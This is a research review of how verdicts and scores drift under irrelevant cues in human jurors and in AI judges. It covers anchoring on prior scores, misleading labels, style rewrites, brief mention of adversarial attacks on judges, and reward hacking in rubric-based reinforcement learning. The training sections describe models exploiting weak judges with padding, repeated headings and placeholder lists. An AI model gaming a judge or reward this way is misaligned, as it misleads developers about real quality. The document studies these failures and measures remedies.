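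The evidence that the verdict form affects liability is now better than the evidence that it affects damages. Schmidt and Diamond did not measure damages, and the higher awards come from one experiment, by Wiggins and Breckler. Greene and Bornstein contrast it with a study by Zickafoose and Bornstein, in which some jurors chose amounts for medical bills, lost income and pain and then added them up, while others chose a total and then divided it. The totals did not differ, which makes it less likely that people award more simply because they answer more questions. Wiggins and Breckler's result could still have a different explanation, since jurors who have just confirmed in writing that a statement injured someone may take the injury more seriously.

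A juror could have the same impression of every fact and apply the same standard of proof, or cutoff, with both forms, but reach a different verdict on liability because the special form makes one weak point decisive. The form would then be changing how the juror combines several judgments, which a model with a single latent score leaves out. If so, jurors make more mistakes with a general form, because the law requires the plaintiff to prove every element.

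But separate questions do not necessarily make jurors better at applying the law. *Diverging Decisions?* also summarises two experiments by Sood on criminal cases. In one, jurors who worked through a sequence of questions acquitted more often than those who gave a general verdict, but understood the law no better. In the other, about a mercy killing, the effect of the format depended on whether the defendant was Christian or Muslim.

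### Hearing about the injury before deciding on fault

Even when jurors answer separate questions, they may already have heard how badly the victim was hurt when they decide whether a driver was careless. Courts can prevent this by splitting the trial into stages, so the jury decides liability before hearing evidence about damages. Greene and Bornstein report that in an early study of federal trials in northern Illinois (Zeisel and Callahan, 1963), defendants won 79% of the split trials and 42% of the ordinary ones.

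If plaintiffs won the remainder, their odds of winning were about five times higher in ordinary trials than in split trials. That converts to 0.9 standard deviations, about the same as the average difference between high and low anchors in legal experiments. But Zeisel and Callahan did not assign trials to the two formats at random, and judges may have been more likely to split trials in which the case for liability was weak. Also, the variation in this calculation is between different cases, whereas in most anchoring experiments it is between people judging the same case. So the similar effect sizes are not good evidence that verdicts drift as much as amounts.

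Mock-jury experiments avoid the problem of selection. Horowitz and Bordens (1990) gave mock juries the same evidence about a toxic chemical in a single-stage or two-stage trial. Most juries found for the plaintiff in the single-stage trial and for the defendant in the two-stage trial, yet the average award was lower in the single-stage trial. Perhaps some juries that doubted the defendant's fault found liability out of sympathy and gave a smaller award to compensate for their doubts. Whatever the reason, the verdict and the award moved in opposite directions, so we cannot always treat a verdict as a less sensitive measure of whatever influences an award.

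Greene and Bornstein, drawing on Jonathan Casper, give two reasons why evidence of an injury might affect liability. Jurors may blame the defendant more after hearing about the consequences, which changes their impression of the defendant, or they may require less proof because the plaintiff needs the money, which lowers their cutoff for finding liability. Asking jurors to rate how carelessly the defendant behaved would help distinguish the two explanations, since sympathy that only lowered the standard of proof should not change that rating.

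Information about fault itself can also cause drift if the law excludes it. Diamond and Salerno describe an experiment by Landsman and Rakos (1994) in which judges and jurors read one of three versions of a product liability case, with a piece of potentially biasing evidence either admissible, inadmissible or absent. Both groups found the defendant liable more often after seeing the evidence, whether or not it was admissible. A change in their impression seems the more likely explanation here, because people who learn something damaging about a defendant have trouble reasoning as if they didn't know it.

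### The decision before this one

Decision-makers often handle cases one after another, and one case should have no bearing on the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied sequences of yes-or-no decisions by US asylum judges, loan officers in India and Major League Baseball umpires. All three groups alternated between yes and no too often. The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Loan officers on flat pay were up to 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the one before.

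Umpires decide whether a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. For pitches near the edge of the zone, the difference was about 3.5 percentage points. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place. The cutoff model predicts this larger effect at the edge.

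Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end, as when someone expects tails after three heads. A judge who has just granted asylum expects the next applicant to have a weaker claim, and that expectation affects how the judge sees the evidence. The researchers could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average claim looks poor after a strong one. In both explanations, the judge's impression of the claim changes. A judge trying to fill a quota, however, could think just as well of the second applicant and still demand more before saying yes. Chen and colleagues found that quotas and a wish to treat both sides fairly fitted the evidence less well.

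The impression and the cutoff are hard to separate clearly here. An umpire who expects a ball needs to see a clearer strike before calling one. We could describe this as a lower overall estimate of the chance that the pitch was a strike, or as a higher cutoff for the visual evidence.

The effects are small. A change of 3.5 percentage points in an evenly balanced decision is only about 0.08 standard deviations, far less than the average effect of anchors on numerical answers in legal experiments. But the previous pitch is a much weaker cue than a lawyer's demand for $5 million, and nobody asked the umpires to estimate how many inches inside or outside the zone a pitch had been. Those estimates might have shifted just as little. The loan officers' errors shrank when they earned more for accurate decisions, whereas paying people for accuracy did not help in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The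 reason could be that one task required yes-or-no answers and the other required amounts, but it could just as easily be that the two biases differ.

### When examples become rare

Sequences can also affect verdicts more gradually. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range later fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when they were warned about the change, or when they were told to be consistent and paid for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

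The same thing happened with more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more ambiguous ones. The asylum judges and umpires became less likely to repeat the answer they had just given, while Levari's participants kept finding blue dots and threats as the clear examples disappeared.

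Whether this is drift depends on the task. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas may sensibly accept a speckled one as ripe, but a radiologist should not start calling harmless lumps tumours because real tumours have become rare. A developer who uses an AI judge or a human reviewer to find unsafe answers would want a fixed standard, like the radiologist's. Otherwise, the share of answers marked unsafe could stay the same even as the answers improved.

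The word "concept" in the paper's title suggests that the cutoff moved, and that people accepted a more purple dot as blue. But the same results would appear if a purplish dot looked bluer among very purple ones. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could ask people to reproduce each dot's colour with a slider. If the reproductions stayed the same while the verdicts changed, people were seeing the same colour and naming it differently. Replacing the yes-or-no question with a rating of blueness from 0 to 6 would not distinguish them, because people can also stretch a rating scale to fit what they have been shown, as the Texans' ratings of punitive damages cases suggest.

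## Tests of AI judges with irrelevant scores and misleading style

Researchers can show an AI judge the same text hundreds of times, with and without an irrelevant cue, and no run affects the next. Mock jurors remember what they have seen, so they cannot judge the same trial afresh. Repeated runs let researchers measure small shifts in an AI judge's scores and separate drift from noise. Researchers could also ask for a score in some runs and a pass/fail verdict in others, but they have mostly tested one form of answer at a time.

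### A low score from an earlier review

Developers sometimes have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the score for an earlier draft can remain in the judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score affects the judge's next score. They used 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional, and their wording stayed the same throughout the experiment.

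Eight other models graded the texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the threshold for acceptance. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and a rubric. Others added that the text was a revision. A third set also included an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 runs, 185,271 gave a valid score.

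Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the prior score than when it gave no information about earlier drafts. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell the most, by 0.706 points, or 0.44 standard deviations. GPT-4.1's average fell by only 0.411 points, but that was 0.67 standard deviations because its scores varied less. In legal experiments on people, the average difference between those who saw an anchor and those who did not was 0.58 standard deviations. These units are not quite the same, since people's scores vary because their opinions differ, while the models' scores vary across repeated runs and different texts.

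The fall in scores is drift when a developer wants the second evaluation to be independent, as developers usually do. The prior score was also weak evidence about the revised draft, because it supposedly belonged to an earlier one. Still, a judge could reasonably give some weight to an earlier opinion, and the judge was not told that the prior scores were random.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell by an average of 0.227 points even in cases where a model's average score for a text had started between 3.0 and 4.5. The drift therefore was not only due to texts near the top of the scale having little room to rise. The type of task made more difference. Scores for code review fell by only 0.047 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three types.

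The experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the attempt number always appeared with it. It also doesn't show whether a high prior score would raise new scores, since every prior score was below the acceptance mark. None of the eight models is among the leading models of late 2026.

### How lower scores became rejections

A fall in the average score matters to a developer mainly if it changes which texts the judge accepts:

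| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

The increases in the last two rows could be due to chance. Among the other models, Gemma-2-9B's average score fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell further. For each tenth of a point lost, acceptance fell by about 8 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 3.5 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The cutoff model predicts a steeper fall in acceptance for judges that give many scores just above 4.0 than for judges that give few.

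Kapetanovic and colleagues computed these acceptance rates from the scores, counting every score of 4.0 or more as an acceptance. Each judge also gave a yes or no on acceptance in the same reply, but the researchers did not use those answers. The table therefore shows the effect of applying a cutoff to drifting scores, not whether a judge asked only for a pass or fail would have rejected as many texts. Such a judge might apply its own standard for a pass, and a prior score might affect it less because it wouldn't have to produce a number.

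A low rate of changed acceptances would not have shown that the scores were stable either. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) shows that a judge's whole scale can stretch away from the cutoff or shrink towards it without changing any pass/fail verdicts.

### Does the size of the prior score matter?

If a judge starts from the prior score and adjusts, a prior score of 1.0 should pull its answer down further than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and one piece of creative writing. A language model assigns probabilities to candidates for the next piece of text, then chooses one. The researchers read these probabilities at the point where the score begins.

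With no information about earlier drafts, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% and the digit 4 a probability of 7%. When the prompt included a prior score, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%, and the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. Scores could include decimals, so an answer beginning with 4 might be 4.2 or 4.5. Changing the prior score between 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference.

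GPT-4.1 does not seem to have used the prior score as a starting point and adjusted from it. All four prior scores were below the acceptance mark, so each implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text. GPT-4.1 may have treated the score more like a verdict, responding to the rejection and ignoring the size of the number. A note that the text was a revision, with no score, had already lowered the average to 4.80, nearly a third of the total fall. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers would need to add an irrelevant number that was not a score.

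The researchers chose this text because the effect on it was strong, and the pattern is not general. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of it, while the prior score had almost no effect on two larger Llama models. GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on another text, a summary used to test two possible remedies, where each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. If the relationship is linear, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the new score by about 0.82 points and a prior score of 3.9 lowered it by only about 0.05, much as in ordinary anchoring.

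### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

One remedy was an instruction to analyse the summary step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring it. The other was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and any note about revisions. GPT-4.1 graded the summary 100 times without a prior score and 100 times with each of four prior scores under every version of the prompt:

| Prompt | Average without a prior score | Average with a prior score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
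|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning did not reduce the total drift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it. With the warning, scores still fell, but the drop was now about the same whatever the prior score was.

The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores overall, but a text with a low prior score was still at the same disadvantage as before. The average rose by 0.23 points in runs with a prior score and by 0.26 points in runs with no prior score to ignore. A developer who looked only at the runs with a prior score could easily conclude that the warning had solved the problem, because it lifted their average above the acceptance mark.

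Results from one model and one summary are weak evidence against either remedy. The warning worked better in a second experiment, which used labels instead of scores.

### A wrong label in place of a low score

The second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had classified each case as compliant, drifting away from the approved campaign, or prohibited. Because these verdicts are categories, they are closer to yes-or-no verdicts than scores from 0 to 5 are.

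An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of the cases, and GPT-4.1 judged them again. It corrected 21.62% when the prompt did not mention the earlier label, but only 11.26% when the prompt included the wrong label and presented it as the result of a prior evaluation. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier in 66% of cases without the label and 82% with it. The 66% rate shows that many of these cases were hard even without a misleading label.

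The older classifier had got the other 219 cases right, and for each the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 76.26% without the wrong label and 68.49% with it. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label in the prompt. Some of these might also have changed on a rerun without the label, so the fall of 7.76 percentage points in accuracy is the safer measure of the label's effect.

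With the warning, accuracy on these cases was 74.43% whether or not the prompt contained a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to that label. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear benefit. On the cases that the older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected a larger share with either remedy, but including the wrong label still lowered that share by about 7 percentage points with the warning and 14 with step-by-step reasoning.

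Categorical verdicts can drift when the cue is itself a verdict, as the compatibility principle would suggest. On the common scale for verdicts and amounts, the wrong label shifted corrections by 0.43 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.21, while the prior score shifted GPT-4.1's scores by 0.67. The larger shift in scores fits the hypothesis that graded judgments drift more than verdicts. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the texts, questions and cues all differed, and the verdicts used three labels rather than pass or fail.

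### Misleading style in comparisons and scores

A cue can also be part of the text being judged. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote answers to make them more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing their facts. They tested four open-weight judges, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, on MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from several models.

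Each judge first chose the better of two answers. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer and asked again, counting a flip if the judge now preferred it. They ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and combined the results. In a separate test, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers ranked the two answers by score.

The rewriting flipped about 35% of the pairwise preferences and 9% of the rankings derived from scores. The difference was similar for all three styles and all four judges. In this test, graded judgments on a bounded scale were more stable than choices between two options. This result doesn't contradict the hypothesis about yes-or-no verdicts, because a pairwise comparison, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, doesn't measure an answer against a standard.

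Ties explain part of the difference. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, so the correct result was a tie. The judges' scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, though they were allowed to. When a judge picks a winner between two equally good answers, it often does so based on style.

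The measure also favours scores because a score can drift a long way without changing which answer ranks higher. Suppose the winning answer has a 6 and the losing one a 4, and a confident tone raises the 4 to a 5. The ranking is the same, so the researchers would count no flip. Rounding can also keep two answers tied when the same change of tone would decide a direct comparison.

The 9% figure shows how often style changed the order of two answers, and gives little information about how far style moved their scores. That may be enough for a developer who uses scores only to choose between answers, but one who compares each score with an acceptance threshold, or uses it as a training signal, needs to know how far the scores shifted.

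Another of the researchers' tests shows that scores have an advantage beyond hiding small shifts. In each pair, one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the judges chose the better one much less often in direct comparisons, especially if the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions. Rankings derived from scores stayed about as accurate as before. The test counted a tie as a mistake, so the judges could not do well by giving both answers the same score.

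The advantage of assertive answers also affected model rankings. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the rankings. The three models rose considerably in the ranking based on direct comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

### Flip rates beyond chance

The judges in that study date from 2024. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026). They compared five language models from 2026 and two from 2024 with eight typed decision models, which are much cheaper to run because they return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text.

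All the tests were pairwise comparisons. The researchers sent each original prompt twice and then sent versions with an added cue, such as a claim that most people preferred the other answer. They measured the excess, which is the flip rate with the cue minus the flip rate on a plain repeat.

They called a judge biased on a test if they were reasonably confident that the cue changed more than 5 choices in 100 beyond chance. The typical typed decision model had a lower raw flip rate than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but after subtracting chance changes, its rate was lower in only three. Typed decision models almost never change their choice when a judgment is repeated, so their low raw flip rates had hidden how strongly they responded to cues.

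Each typed decision model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. When the two answers swapped places, the excess reached 24 per 100 for one of these models. It was 37 and 21 for the two language models from 2024, and at most 6 for the five from 2026. But all five newer language models switched away from the better answer too often when the researchers padded it with extra words, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the 2024 models, favored padding.

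An emotional tone had the largest effect on typed decision models. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may not be drift, because the two answers were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can easily damage. Without human ratings of the rewritten answers, we can't tell how many of the changed choices were mistakes.

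The probabilities from typed decision models also show directly that choices can hide drift. For several cues, on 19% to 24% of prompts, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points but its choice stayed the same. The choice changed about as often. In most tests, cues reversed close calls much more often than confident choices. They changed 30% of the choices that a model had made with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those made with a probability above 90%. Emotional rewrites and invented citations added to the better answer were exceptions, and often reversed even confident choices.

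### Scores and verdicts from the same judge

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that asks the same AI judge for a score and, in a separate request, a pass/fail verdict on the same texts under the same misleading cue. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares yes-or-no answers, five-point ratings and scores out of 100 from the same judges, but doesn't test a misleading cue. Three other studies come close in different ways.

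Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, put the same kinds of cue to three typed decision models in two forms. In pairwise comparisons, the prompt claimed that 80% of earlier readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and the researchers then reversed the claim. In scoring, it claimed that readers had rated a single text either high or low. The table gives the resulting shift in the probability of choosing a text, in percentage points, and the shift in its score, as a percentage of the scale:

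| Task | Jev, choice | Jev, score | Clef Flash, choice | Clef Flash, score | Perplexity Decider, choice | Perplexity Decider, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 13.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 27.8 | 21.2 |
| Helpfulness | 13.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 19.1 | 10.3 |
| Summaries | 12.7 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 6.9 |

Choices moved more than scores in seven of the nine comparisons. But the cue was also stronger in the choices, because reversing the claim raised one text's approval and lowered the other's. The choices and scores also used different texts, and ten percentage points of probability may not be equivalent to a tenth of a rating scale.

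A claim about an earlier judge's opinion gave a different result. Jev's scores for summaries were higher by 5.2% of the scale when the claimed opinion was favourable rather than unfavourable, but its choices between summaries shifted by only 0.28 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Whether scores or choices drift more may therefore depend on the cue, even for the same judge and a similar task.

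*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is closer to the comparison we need because it includes both ratings and yes-or-no answers from 25 judges, but the researchers changed the wording of the instructions and added no misleading information. Each judge evaluated an item twice with one wording and twice with another, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that arose with identical wording. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they answered yes or no on whether a statement was correct.

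Coherence still had the largest loss of agreement after the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, so the additional room for inconsistency on a five-point scale doesn't fully explain the gap. The subject of the question may explain more, since "coherent" is a vaguer standard than "factually correct". No item appeared in both tasks, and, as with liability and damages, the form of the answer changed together with the question. Lost agreement also includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the new wording made judges systematically harsher or more generous.

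The pattern reversed on moral questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models 20 moral dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. In some runs, a model rated how acceptable each course was. In others, it answered yes or no when asked either whether it approved of a course or whether it opposed it. A model that approves of a course should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so its decision should be the same under both wordings.

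Huang put the ratings and the yes-or-no answers on a common scale from −1 to 1. Ratings from equivalent questions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model. Switching between "approve" and "oppose" shifted the yes-or-no decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.91, the largest shift in the study, when it answered without extended reasoning. Most of this shift came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest came from a preference for whichever option the prompt listed last. Several models shifted much less, so comparing 0.91 with 0.21 exaggerates the usual difference between decisions and ratings. The shifts in decisions were concentrated in dilemmas where a model rated the two courses of action nearly equally, as the cutoff model predicts.

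The instability seems to come more from the yes-or-no format than from having to decide. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, the decisions agreed well with the ratings (typical correlation 0.87). Balancing the words and their order did not remove every bias, because some newer models tended to answer affirmatively whatever the options were called. A rating has no "yes" or "no" to favour, so yes-or-no verdicts can drift for reasons that don't affect scores, in addition to any drift in the judge's opinion of the text.

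### Deliberate attacks

Results for ordinary changes of style may not carry over to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for whatever works best against a judge. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that AI judges of the time were significantly more vulnerable to attack when they gave absolute scores than when they compared two texts. Tripathi's team later found the reverse for style. Yes-or-no verdicts are also vulnerable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models that check answers against a reference solution can accept responses with no real content.

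## Training experiments with pass/fail and graded rewards

Reinforcement learning searches for an AI judge's weaknesses much as an attacker would, though no one intends it to, because each update makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the judge rewarded. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model's measured reward rises but it gets no better at the intended task.

A bias too small to matter in one judgment can have a large effect over many training updates. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have an overconfident tone, and the judge's slight preference for that tone raises the odds of an answer having it by 5% at every update. After 100 updates, 57% of the answers have the tone, and after 200, more than 99% do.

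Some training algorithms also magnify small differences in reward. Most experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which favours answers that score above their group's average. It divides each answer's lead or shortfall by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose eight answers are equally good, but four get an extra 0.01 for their tone. Those four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the difference had been 5 points. The extra 0.01 would not change a pass/fail reward unless it lifted those four answers over the cutoff, in which case the advantages would again be +1 and −1.

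### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An AI judge marked every criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The rubrics they analysed averaged about 26 criteria, so the yes-or-no verdicts combined into a graded reward that could rise in steps of roughly 4%.

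The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but did not influence training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of each.

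Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share can rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of wrong credits doesn't grow. But between steps 200 and 450, the medical model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

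In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Under the instructions, the judge should have marked such a criterion as not met. A pass/fail judge cannot record partial success, and these judges sometimes counted it as a pass.

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained by the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

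The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. After training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The imbalance in weight probably explains much of the decline in quality, but the researchers didn't test this by training a model on rubrics with more penalties.

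The panel's judgments without a rubric may also be biased. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer language models often stop preferring a better answer when it is padded with extra words, so the panel may have judged the trained model's long answers too harshly. However, those answers also contained more false claims.

Rubrics written by AI can contain mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for putting the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 at 0.0%. The evidence supplied with the question included no prevention trials, so it didn't support any figure.

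Pass/fail criteria don't prevent reward hacking. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained every model in their experiment on pass/fail criteria, so we can't tell from it whether graded criteria would have made the problem better or worse.

### Randomly dropping criteria

A developer who sees only the training judge's scores may not notice when reward hacking begins. To detect it, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers to questions from outside the training data.

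When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the scores it received from both judges rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

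A fixed difference in strictness between the judges could explain a constant gap, but not one score falling while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could widen if the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed. They also found that late answers relied heavily on repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the explanation that the model was exploiting the training judge.

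Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same question lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with later scores and gaps averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Test questions | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's peak score | Stronger judge's later score | Gap between judges (points) |
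|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| Scientific | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| Scientific | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even on scientific questions, where it helped most, about four-fifths of the gap remained. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given better scores than continuing to train with it. But a developer needs a stronger judge to find the peak, while dropout requires no extra judging.

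Dropout may work by making any single criterion less reliable to exploit, though Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points over many steps, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and only 1 point for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer that does well on one criterion than for one that is better in several ways.

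Overlapping criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and this improved the stronger judge's scores further. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the later medical score to 27.0%, below the result with no intervention. Each setup had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

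### Changes that pass/fail verdicts cannot show

Pass/fail verdicts can hide changes in the scores behind them, and Cole worked out exactly which ones. Take a stretch, which multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff t by a positive number d:

new score = t + d × (old score − t)

Every score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes. The table shows a stretch with d = 2 and a pass cutoff of 3. In the three-grade version, a second cutoff at 2 separates "partly met" from "not met".

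| Old score | New score | Pass/fail, before and after | Three grades, before | Three grades, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | Fail | Not met | Not met |
| 2.2 | 1.4 | Fail | Partly met | Not met |
| 2.8 | 2.6 | Fail | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3.2 | 3.4 | Pass | Fully met | Fully met |
| 4.0 | 5.0 | Pass | Fully met | Fully met |

The average score falls from 2.64 to 2.28. Only the three-grade version shows a change, because the second answer drops from "partly met" to "not met".

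Cole proves that a third grade removes this ambiguity if the scores follow a bell curve before and after the change. If the scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the share of answers above a cutoff t is Φ((m − t)/s), so a pass rate determines (m − t)/s but not m and s separately. For example, a pass rate of 31% at a cutoff of 3 means that (m − 3)/s is about −0.5, which fits both m = 2.5 with s = 1 and m = 2 with s = 2. The basic cutoff model avoids the problem only by setting s to 1.

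The second cutoff gives a second equation. In the first case, 69% of answers score above 2, so (m − 2)/s is 0.5. In the second case, 50% do, so (m − 2)/s is 0. Subtracting the value at the pass cutoff leaves 1/s, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. This gives s, and either equation then gives m. A stretch would change both m and s, so we can detect it. Comparing verdicts on different criteria can't replace the third grade, because stretching the scores doesn't change the correlations between them.

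The proof depends on both cutoffs staying fixed. In Cole's training runs, the cutoffs seemed to move by more than sampling error could explain. If scores don't follow a bell curve, changes within a grade can also go unnoticed, as when an answer that fully meets a criterion moves from 4.0 to 5.0. Adding grades would reveal some of these changes, but no finite number would reveal them all.

Another kind of change stays hidden even if the judge reports exact scores. Suppose a general improvement in a model's answers raises its scores on three criteria by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If a flattering style raises them by the same amounts, no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two. Cole constructed an example with seven criteria and three grades, which allow 2,187 combinations. Two hypothetical models matched in how often they produced each combination, although their predicted accuracy differed by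 18 percentage points. Detecting such a difference requires outside evidence, such as correct answers that the judge hasn't seen.

Cole tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. Cole fitted bell curves to the scores for seven criteria on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. Stretching one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 gave 14 cases. None of the stretches changed the pass/fail results, but all 14 changed the three-grade results. With 1,024 answers and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time on MATH and 97.7% on SciBench. These are best-case figures because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer would have to estimate.

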